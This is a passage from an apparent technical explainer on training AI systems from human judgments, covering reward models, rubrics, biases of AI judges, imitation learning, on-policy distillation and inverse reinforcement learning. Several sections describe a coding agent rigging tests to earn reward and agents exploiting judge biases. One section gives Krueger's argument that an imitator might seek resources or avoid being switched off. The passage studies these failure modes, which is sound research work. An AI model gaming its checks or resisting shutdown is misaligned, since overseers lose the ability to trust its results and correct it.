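However, the designers have to recognise the important decisions in advance to oversample them. They could watch for unusually large rewards and include more of those situations later, but this fails for a disaster that has not happened yet. Christiano expects that very rare decisions with very high stakes will require simulations, and that there are limits to how well any method can handle them.

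### Sparse rewards and hints

Almost every possible string of characters is useless as an email or a patch. If an untrained agent repairs a certain bug once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that its first 1,000 attempts will all score 0, in which case training has nothing to reinforce.

Designers can give partial credit, for example for each test that passes. Christiano thinks that such help is important, but that it should not redefine the task. He prefers to keep the true reward as the goal and to treat partial credit as a hint whose influence fades during training:

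training reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × hint

Here β, the weight on the hint, starts near 1 and falls to 0. If the hint stayed at full strength, an agent that passed 19 of 20 tests by ignoring the one that exposes the bug would keep receiving a reward of 0.95. Demonstrations of good patches can also serve as hints.

Reward shaping means adjusting the reward to guide the agent towards good behaviour. Leike and colleagues suggest it for users who have some idea of which steps matter. One kind of shaping can stay in place permanently. The designers give each situation s a score h(s) for how promising it looks, and add h(s′) − h(s) to the agent's reward for a step from s to s′. Over an episode without discounting, these additions sum to h(end) − h(start). If h is the same at the end of every episode, the shaping gives no policy an advantage, and an agent that makes progress and then undoes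 it gets no net reward for doing so.

### Judgments that cost more than the behaviour

A reward that reflects everything H cares about will be expensive to compute. If running the agent for one episode costs 1 unit and H's evaluation costs 10, the total depends on how many episodes H scores:

| Episodes H scores | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|
| All | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

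Scoring one episode in a hundred adds 10% to the cost of training. A human overseer who needs ten minutes per transcript would take about 83 years of full-time work to score a million episodes, and ten months to score one in a hundred of them.

The agent then has to learn from the other 99 episodes without a score from H. This is the setting of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and the usual solution is a reward model. Leike and colleagues point out that using a reward model separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The designers can inspect the reward model on its own and reuse it with a more capable agent. H also only has to judge the outcome, because the training algorithm works out which of the agent's steps led to it.

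However, a few evaluations may not contain enough information to identify what H wants. An overseer that takes a lot of resources to run may also make the agent less competitive. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works. Wei Dai questioned this, because an agent with a simple reward can learn to predict it accurately and test many candidate actions against that prediction. If the reward comes from an overseer that uses ten times as many resources as the agent, the agent can only model it roughly and test fewer actions, so it might lose to a rival whose reward takes fewer resources to compute.

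### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

When H's judgments are comparisons, designers usually connect them to scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that H prefers transcript a to transcript b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%.

To fit the model, the designers collect pairs of transcripts, usually two attempts at the same task, and H picks the better one in each pair. A neural network, typically a language model that outputs a single number instead of text, assigns a score to each transcript. If transcript a scores 1.2 and transcript b scores 0.2, the network predicts that H will pick a with probability 0.73. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to H's choice, so it is 0.31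 if H picks a and 1.31 if H picks b. The training algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce this loss, which raises the score of the chosen transcript relative to the other one, and the change is larger when the network gave H's choice a lower probability.

After training the network on many comparisons, the designers test it on pairs left out of training, and then use its scores as rewards. In Leike and colleagues' design, H keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, so the reward model is also trained on the agent's newer behaviour. Otherwise, the agent can drift into behaviour that the reward model was never trained on and overrates.

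Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The difference between two scores reflects how reliably H picks one transcript over the other, which need not match how much better that transcript is. In the earlier example, H picked the slightly better patch 98% of the time, which the formula converts to a lead of about 3.8 points for that patch. If two patches differ in value by 0.2 but H's comparison is ten times as noisy, the better one gets the same lead. A trivial improvement that anyone can see may therefore raise the score as much as a large one that is harder to judge. Asking H how much better the preferred transcript is, as Christiano proposes, would supply the missing information.

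### Rubrics and automatic checks

If H only has to rate an answer from 1 to 10, H must also decide what counts. A rubric is a written list of criteria that makes this explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of thousands of questions in medicine and science, with a reference answer as its guide. Another model then judged which criteria an answer met. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

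R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls (mistakes that the answer should avoid) 0.9.

For the coding agent, a rubric might require that the patch fixes the bug (essential), leaves the existing tests alone (pitfall), adds a new test (important) and includes an explanation (optional). The weights add up to 2.9. If an agent rigs the tests and the judge marks the bug as fixed, the agent fails only the pitfall criterion and scores 2.0/2.9 ≈ 0.69. An honest attempt that meets every criterion except fixing the bug scores 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66. The cheating agent scores slightly higher, even though the judge detected the tampering, because a weighted sum lets strengths make up for faults.

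Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Compared with ratings made without a rubric, this improved a small model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from the small model learning what GPT-4o-mini rates highly. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond because its questions are multiple-choice.

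A further experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training on plain ratings gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%. Combining the two, by writing the rubric from reference answers, raised it to 35.9%, about the same as a rubric written by people (34.8%). A single generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

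A verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses that such rewards work only where there is a ground truth to check against. Rubrics extend training to tasks without one, and can also help where an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

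### AI judges and their biases

Human judgments are expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, estimated that having three people label each of 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500. Scores from two AI judges cost them $77.81. But AI judges have biases, which matter more when their verdicts serve as a reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the trained model may learn to exploit these biases instead of giving better answers.

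In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured such biases in two language-model judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They changed one feature of a comparison at a time, such as the order of the answers, and counted how often the verdict changed. They then subtracted the changes that occur when a judge gets the same prompt twice. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, changed about 7 verdicts in 100 when the answers swapped places and 4 in 100 when the prompt was repeated unchanged, so the order accounts for about 3. The table shows the changes per 100 verdicts after this subtraction.

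| What changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone in one answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared from the newer judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the judges of 2026 mark them down, so an agent that learned to write at length for the older judge would lose reward with the newer ones. Emotional tone and fake citations still change many of the newer judges' verdicts, mostly against the answers that contain them. Some of this may be good judgment, since an angry rewrite can make an answer less clear and a reader has reason to distrust an invented source. If the judges also mark down answers with real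 citations, which Lukassen and colleagues did not test, an agent would learn to leave out its sources.

Position bias is still strong in typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that is cheaper to run and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found that swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias by construction, but doubles the number of queries. Counting changed verdicts can also understate the problem for training. For several kinds of bias, including position and emotional tone, on 19% to 24% of prompts the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. If that probability is the reward, the agent still gains from the shift.

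Judges can also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned the hidden tests of a coding benchmark into rubric criteria, so they knew which tests each program failed. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed test as passed, and divided the rate for its own programs by the rate for those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 6 for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, but below 2 for most of the twelve judges. GPT-5 was nonetheless the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

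On another benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found much more favouritism in direct comparisons than in rubric grading or ratings. Designers who switch to comparisons to reduce noise may therefore get a more biased judge. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Yang and colleagues tested models on pairs of answers that two other AI judges had scored as about equally good. They measured how often a model picked its own answer regardless of which was shown first, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own. The difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had favoured its own programs in the coding test of Pombal and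 colleagues, with a ratio of 1.8, so a bias measured on one task may not carry over to another. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the judge compared the answers on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and then took a majority vote.

Self-preference can distort a ranking of different models more than it distorts training. The method Gunjal and colleagues used draws 16 answers to each question from the same agent and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a bonus that all 16 share cancels out. But if the judge passes both broken and working programs, they get the same score, and training does not favor the working ones.

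## Imitation learning: rewarding the agent for acting like the overseer

Under direct supervision, H judges A's work, and A can learn to exploit any error in the judgments. In imitation learning, H does the task and A learns to behave the same way, so nobody has to rate A's work. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes two main families of methods for learning from records of what an expert saw and did. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's choices directly, while adversarial methods train a second model to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

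### Copying demonstrations

For behavioural cloning, H performs the task many times, and the designers record what H had seen before each step and what H did next. A neural network takes the history h and gives a probability π(a | h) to every possible action a. Training reduces the same kind of loss as for a reward model, here added up over H's actions:

minimise the average, over H's transcripts, of Σ −ln π(a | h)

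Minimizing the loss makes H's transcripts as probable as possible under A's policy, so statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In a language model, the actions are tokens, the short pieces of text it writes one after another, and the procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

A coding agent trained this way learns to open the file, run the failing test and edit the faulty line because the programmer in the transcripts did. It gets no reward for passing the tests, so it doesn't learn to rig them unless the programmer rigged them.

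However, the network trains only on situations that H got into. If A departs from what H would have done in 1% of steps, a 100-step transcript has a 63% chance of containing at least one departure. A may then face a situation that no demonstration covers, such as a half-edited file that won't compile, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) says that cloning tends to need a lot of data because of these compounding errors.

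### Training against a discriminator

Ho and Ermon let A practise. In each round, A attempts the task, and a second network, the discriminator D, receives steps from A's transcripts and from H's. For each situation s and action a, it estimates the probability D(s, a) that the step came from A. The training algorithm first adjusts D to make these estimates more accurate. It then gives A a reward of −ln D(s, a) for each step and adjusts A's policy, with a limit on how far the policy can move in one round. The two networks pull the same expression in opposite directions:

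minimise over π, maximise over D: E_A[ln D(s, a)] + E_H[ln(1 − D(s, a))]

where E_A is the average over A's steps and E_H the average over H's. A step that D gives a 90% chance of being A's earns 0.11, and one that D finds impossible to call earns 0.69. If A behaves exactly as H does, D can do no better than 0.5 everywhere. With the best possible D, the expression measures how far A's behaviour is from H's, and it reaches its minimum only when the two match.

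Because A also gets rewards in situations H never reached, it can learn to return to familiar ones. On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, the adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, it matched the expert, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task and requires no practice, whereas the adversarial method needed about as much practice as it had taken to train the experts from rewards.

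### The block tower

Both procedures assume that A can do what H does. Christiano uses a block tower to illustrate what happens otherwise. H stacks the blocks quickly, and 99% of its towers stay standing. A is clumsier, so its towers always fall if it stacks quickly but can stand if it stacks slowly, which H never does.

Let q be the fraction of attempts in which A stacks quickly. Every demonstration shows fast stacking, so the loss from cloning H's choice of speed is −ln q. The loss is 4.61 if A is fast 1% of the time, 0.69 if it is fast half the time, and 0 if it is always fast. Training therefore moves A towards always stacking quickly, which makes every tower fall.

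Scoring whole transcripts, including the result, doesn't change this. A can't build a fast tower that stands, so the 99% of H's transcripts in which the tower stands have probability 0 whatever q is. The other 1%, in which H's tower fell, become more probable the more often A stacks quickly.

Now suppose that a discriminator sees both the speed and the result:

| Transcript | H | A, if always fast | A, if always slow |
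|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, tower stands | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, tower falls | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Slow, tower stands | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For each kind of transcript, the best discriminator outputs A's frequency divided by the sum of A's and H's frequencies. If A is always fast, the output for a fallen tower is 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99, and the reward is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. Only A builds slowly, so the output for a slow tower is 1 and the reward is 0. Failing fast therefore gets slightly more reward than building slowly. The gap is much larger if the discriminator scores each step separately, because A's quick movements before the collapse look just like H's and each gets a reward of 0.69, while slow movements still get 0. More demonstrations don't help, because none shows a slow tower.

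### Why copied work still passes

The copied picture that deceived H under direct supervision can deceive a discriminator too, since a network may be no better than H at identifying the source. The designers could show H how A produced the picture, but they can't give a discriminator that information, because it has to judge each picture without being told who made it. With access to A's internal state, it would recognise A's work every time, whether the picture was original or not. All of A's pictures would then earn a reward of 0, and A would have nothing to learn from.

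Cloning doesn't have quite the same weakness, because a policy that can only produce copies gives almost no probability to H's original pictures and so has a high loss. But a high loss doesn't make A able to draw, and a policy trained to cover everything H might do can put much of its probability on things that A does badly. When Christiano described the problem, he knew of possible alternatives to adversarial training, but none that could plausibly scale to general behaviour in complex environments.

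### Meeting halfway

H could also slow down and give A something it can copy. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a procedure. A still earns reward when the discriminator classifies A's work as H's. H must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to make the discriminator classify H's work as A's.

Suppose A builds a few slow towers. The discriminator learns that slow towers come from A, so H starts to build slowly too. Slowness then no longer distinguishes A from H, but a fallen tower still does, so A does best to build slowly. If the discriminator can recognise a fallen tower and still can't tell A from H, A must be completing the task, because H always does.

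The game can also fail to teach A a task that A is able to do. If H can move only by walking and A only by crawling, the discriminator can always tell them apart, so A can't learn to cross a room from the game. Christiano describes what A can learn as the "intersection" of A's abilities and H's, which may be much smaller than either.

H also has to find a method that suits A, which can be much harder than doing the task. In another of Christiano's examples, a human demonstrates a video game and sometimes collects a star, which A can't learn to do. If the discriminator learns that whoever collects stars is human, A may keep trying to collect them and score very few points, although it could have scored as well as the human. The human can fix this by not collecting stars, but must first work out what the discriminator has learned. With a complicated discriminator, that may take trial and error,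 explanations from the discriminator or help from other AI systems.

To save labour, Christiano suggests involving H in only a few of A's decisions. Without seeing A's proposal, H produces an action meant to look like A's. The discriminator then has to guess which action came from H and which from A. Christiano is not sure that any of this would work.

Some recent methods adapt the demonstrations automatically. Here H is usually a strong model, called the teacher, and A is a smaller one, called the student. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often the student could reach the right answer from each step of a teacher's solutions to maths problems. Where this rate dropped sharply, they let the student finish the solution in its own way, and kept the result only if its answer matched the teacher's. Training on one set of long solutions without these changes lowered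 the average scores of students with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters by 8.7, 10.7 and 6.7 points. Training on the adapted solutions raised scores by 0.2 to 1.1 points compared with no training, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the damage. The method also needs an answer to check against, which open-ended tasks don't have.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proposes rewriting a teacher's corrections to a web-browsing agent in the agent's own style before training on them. Otherwise, training focuses mostly on text that the agent would be very unlikely to write, which is especially common in the teacher's explanations.

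### When H knows more than A

Under direct supervision, it does no harm if H knows things that A doesn't. In imitation learning it can ruin the result, as Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, showed. They prove that if A can see only part of the situation, the best copy of H averages over everything A can't see:

π(o) = E[π_H(s) | A sees o]

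Here π_H(s) gives the probabilities of H's actions in the full situation s, and o is the part of s that A sees. "Imitation gap" is Weihs and colleagues' term for the difference between H's policy and A's copy of it.

In the lighthouse example, an agent starts in the middle of a line and has to reach a goal at one end. H knows which end and walks straight there. A can see only the squares near it, and H goes left in half of the training examples that look the same to A. A therefore learns to go left or right at random until an end comes into view.

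Suppose each end is 10 squares away and A can see one square ahead. H needs 10 steps. The best A could do is pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The copy wanders for 81 steps on average before it sees an end, and needs 91 in total. H never has to search, so its transcripts contain no examples of searching that A could copy.

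Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and the student could see. For each combination, they trained 25 students and ran each through 200 episodes. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when it saw even slightly further. The widest gaps were not always the most harmful.

In another test, the student chose among four doors. The first opened with a ten-digit code and gave a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gave 2 and two gave −2, and only the teacher knew which one gave 2. A student that copies the teacher picks one of these three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. The imitation methods in the experiment scored −0.59. A method that imitated the teacher only where the student could reproduce the teacher's choices, and learned from rewards elsewhere, scored 1.

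### Are harder teachers worse?

The tower and the lighthouse suggest that A should learn from an H close to its own level. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that this depends on the student's size. They fine-tuned ten models on either long, reflective solutions or short solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems, and averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks. The table gives the results for one model family, Qwen2.5.

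| Student's parameters | Trained on long reasoning | Trained on short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama family also switched from short to long reasoning somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest students also did better with a small teacher than with a large one. Mixing one part long reasoning with four parts short raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 45.9, higher than either kind alone.

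In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) report a result that at first seems to suggest the opposite. They fine-tuned students with 8 and 32 billion parameters on each teacher's transcripts of 8,100 command-line tasks that all four teachers had solved. The final loss measures how hard the transcripts were for the larger student to imitate. The other columns give success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

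| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Final loss | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 0.063 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 0.070 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 0.063 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 0.183 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the best students even though it was the weakest at the tasks and by far the hardest to imitate, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest at the tasks, produced the worst.

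Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often the teachers checked the relevant file or folder before acting. In the transcripts, DeepSeek did so for 13.4% of its actions and Claude for 2.5%. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8% when training stopped rewarding it for reproducing the turns that only made checks, even though it could still read those turns. Telling Claude to inspect files before acting raised its larger student's score by about four points, to 19.5%. The larger student also learned slightly more from 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek than from 8,100 successful ones by Claude.

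Student size explains part of the disagreement. Both students were in the size range where Li and colleagues found that harder material helps. But Li and colleagues also found that larger students gain from stronger teachers, and here the strongest teacher was the worst for both students.

A better explanation may be that a high loss can mean two things. A may be unable to do what H does, as with the tower and perhaps with long reasoning in a very small model. Or A may be able to do it but not be in the habit, as when a model that can use a command line doesn't list a folder before changing it. Claude's transcripts may also have contained something like an imitation gap, if Claude skipped checks because it could guess what a weaker student would have had to look up. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but it remains a conjecture because neither study varied A's ability and habits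 separately.

### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation has the student attempt the task and the teacher grade every token. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes attention shifting in this direction, from collecting more of the teacher's transcripts to getting its guidance in the situations students actually reach. An older method, DAgger, similarly asks H what it would have done at each point in A's transcript.

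The teacher doesn't rewrite the attempt. It reads what the student has written so far and computes the probability it would have given to the student's next token. In the version that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, the reward for a token is

ln π_H(token | h) − ln π_A(token | h)

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is +0.59. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. Maximising these rewards minimises the sum of

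KL(π_A ‖ π_H) = Σ π_A(a | h) ln(π_A(a | h) / π_H(a | h))

over the steps of the student's own attempts. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It penalises the student for doing what the teacher would not do, but, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) points out, not for leaving out some of the things the teacher would do.

A reward for every token gives the student far more information than a single reward at the end, and the student's mistakes are less likely to compound because it trains on them. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) credits these two properties for the method's advantages over training on final outcomes and over copying a fixed set of transcripts.

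But this does not solve the problem in the block tower example. If the teacher gives slow stacking a probability of 0.001 and the student is equally likely to stack slowly or fast, a slow move gets a reward of −6.2 and a fast one gets +0.69. The teacher grades A's own work, as an overseer does under direct supervision, but the grade depends on how likely H would have been to do the same thing, not on how well it works for A.

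The method can also fail to teach habits that the student has never tried. To save computation, designers often score only the token the student chose, or a short list of candidates. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), the list holds the student's 16 most probable tokens. If the token that would begin "check the file first" never makes the list, the teacher's scores can't encourage that habit. The scores may also be unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write, so *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats them as a reward whose reliability designers have to examine on the student's own transcripts. The teacher also has to be a model whose probabilities are available, which rules out a human overseer.

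### Does a copy inherit good intentions?

An agent that maximises H's ratings searches for whatever H will rate highly, including harmful actions that H would never have thought of. An imitator has no reason to take an action that H wouldn't take, however well H might rate it. If H is decent and the imitation is faithful, the imitator should behave decently too, without anyone having to define decency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has granted that an exact imitation of a human, unlike an agent trained to maximise human approval, would be as well aligned as the human.

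*Mimicry and meeting halfway* makes a similar argument about adversarial training. In this procedure, only H chooses actions for their effects on the world. H is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a discriminator that can recognise a catastrophe will attribute it to A, and A will lose reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. They hold that being indistinguishable from humans is a safe target for an optimiser, however powerful the optimiser is.

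*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (David Krueger, 2019) argues that a flexible model trained to imitate people's decisions will probably learn to plan, because people plan, but not exactly as they do. For instance, a person might plan a year ahead, while the model learns to plan indefinitely far ahead. If every demonstration lasts an afternoon, the two may act alike in all of them, and planning without a limit may be simpler to learn. Outside training, the unlimited planner might try to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any long-term goal. This resembles the human simulator problem, where two models give the same answers in training for different reasons.

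A defender can answer that a good discriminator would detect such behaviour, since the person would obviously not seize control of the laboratory. But the discriminator would also have to detect subtler plans, and do so in situations unlike those it trained on. Krueger doesn't expect developers to have one that good by the time they need it. He also allows that small errors in the copy may be harmless, and that designers might restrict the model to kinds of solution that don't involve planning.

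The dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players* discusses a related comparison of a language model to an alien actress who can play a human without having human motives, which one of the two speakers finds unconvincing. Similar behaviour is evidence of similar motives, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on how close the imitation is, and imitation can be imprecise. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding agent fine-tuned on its transcripts. The fine-tuned agent used all the same kinds of action as Claude, but its successful attempts shared only about 20% of Claude's tool signatures, a fingerprint of how an agent works.

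Christiano's own objection is more practical. *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it, and concludes that the idea is better than it looks but still seriously flawed. He thinks the main problem is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way. A pure imitator also stops learning when its training ends, while the person it copies can go on learning for years. Developers could let the system keep learning from experience, but its later behaviour would no longer copy anyone's, so the argument from H's decency would not apply to it.

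## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the reward from the overseer's behaviour

An imitator has to copy H's method even when another would suit it better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to avoid this by inferring a reward function from H's behaviour and training A to maximise it. If H builds steady towers quickly and IRL infers that H wants towers that stand, A can stack its blocks slowly and still earn the full reward.

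Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of the method. Some designers only want A to imitate H better, so the inferred reward can differ from H's real aims as long as it helps A act like H. Others want to learn H's preferences, so the inferred reward has to match them. Reward engineering requires learning the preferences, because A will apply the reward in situations that H never faced.

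### The maximum-entropy model

It is not enough to ask for a reward under which H's behaviour is optimal. If every outcome is worth 0, every policy is optimal, so as Abel and Herrmann point out, a reward of zero explains anything H does. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a probabilistic model instead. When actions have predictable results, the probability that H produces a transcript τ is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

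P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Σ e^R(τ′)

The sum runs over every possible transcript τ′. H can make mistakes, but worse mistakes are rarer. A transcript worth 1 point less is about 2.7 times less likely. With only two possible transcripts, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula that designers use to fit reward models.

The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, R(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …. In an extended abstract, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey learn these weights from over 100,000 miles of GPS records of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using features such as road type and number of lanes. Many probability distributions over routes would match the drivers' average use of each kind of road. They use the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

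The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works out how H would behave if the guess were right, and compares the average features of that behaviour with those of H's real transcripts. It then raises the weight of any feature that H's transcripts contain more of, lowers the weight of any they contain less of, and repeats the process until the averages match.

Suppose drivers can take the motorway or the back streets, and they take the motorway on 80% of trips. The only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back streets. With a weight of 0, the model predicts the motorway on 50% of trips, which is too low by 0.3. If each update adds twice the gap to the weight, the first raises the weight to 0.6 and the prediction to 65%. The second raises the weight to 0.91 and the prediction to 71%. The weight settles at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the model predicts 80%.

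In larger problems, each round requires solving a new reinforcement learning task. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original model is also biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The more popular causal version avoids this bias by counting only the randomness in H's own choices.

If H's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches H's average features earns as much of that reward as H does, even if the fitted weights are wrong. This is because the average reward depends only on the average features. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can't match H's averages, because the fitted weights then determine which features it gives up.

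### What H's towers leave out

Suppose a tower can be tall or short and stable or unstable, and H always builds tall, stable towers. Two reward functions might explain this. One gives 10 points for height and 1 for stability, and the other does the reverse.

| Tower | Height matters most | Stability matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Tall and stable | 11 | 11 |
| Tall but unstable | 10 | 1 |
| Short but stable | 1 | 10 |
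| Short and unstable | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, the model gives H's choice the probability

e¹¹ / (e¹¹ + e¹⁰ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73

A hundred such towers have a probability of 0.73¹⁰⁰ under both rewards, so more demonstrations like these don't help tell the rewards apart. But if A can manage only one of the two qualities, the rewards favour opposite choices, and optimising the wrong one earns 1 point instead of 10. The fitting loop doesn't reveal the problem either. If both weights start at 0, they receive identical updates and stay equal, so A ends up indifferent between height and stability only because of where the weights started.

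H's failures would show which quality matters more to H. If height mattered most, the model predicts that about 27% of H's towers would be tall but unstable and almost none would be short but stable. A highly skilled overseer can be a poor source of information about trade-offs because it may never have to compromise. The designers could give H too few blocks to build a tower that is both tall and stable, and see which quality H sacrifices.

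Christiano suggests that they could also ask H, but points out that interpreting the answers requires a model of how H's statements relate to its goals, which nobody can observe directly. Gleave and Toyer note that asking for comparisons avoids the ambiguity but requires more mental effort from the user. Bayesian IRL instead assigns a probability to every reward that fits the behaviour, so A would at least represent its uncertainty about which quality matters. When Gleave and Toyer wrote their primer, this approach had worked only in fairly simple environments.

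### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some rewards would remain indistinguishable even if H acted in every possible situation. Potential shaping, the discounted form of the shaping that can stay in place permanently, changes a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each situation any number at all. As before, the additions cancel out over the episode apart from a constant, so every policy keeps its place in the ranking. Abel and Herrmann cite a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, according to which a shaping term preserves the optimal policy if and only if it has this form.

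This ambiguity does no harm as long as A's actions have the same consequences as H's. Skalse and Abate prove that if the consequences differ, none of the standard models guarantees a reward with the right optimal policy. H's behaviour puts no limit on the reward for an outcome that never occurs when H acts. For example, A's fast towers always fall, but if H's never did, an algorithm could give any reward to a fast tower that falls.

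### Goals without rationality

The maximum-entropy model assumes a particular relation between what H wants and what H does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They describe H as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of H's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

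Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does exactly what H does. Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and prove that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- H wants nothing and would act this way whatever the reward was.
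- H gets a point for each action it in fact takes, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- H loses a point for each action it in fact takes, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

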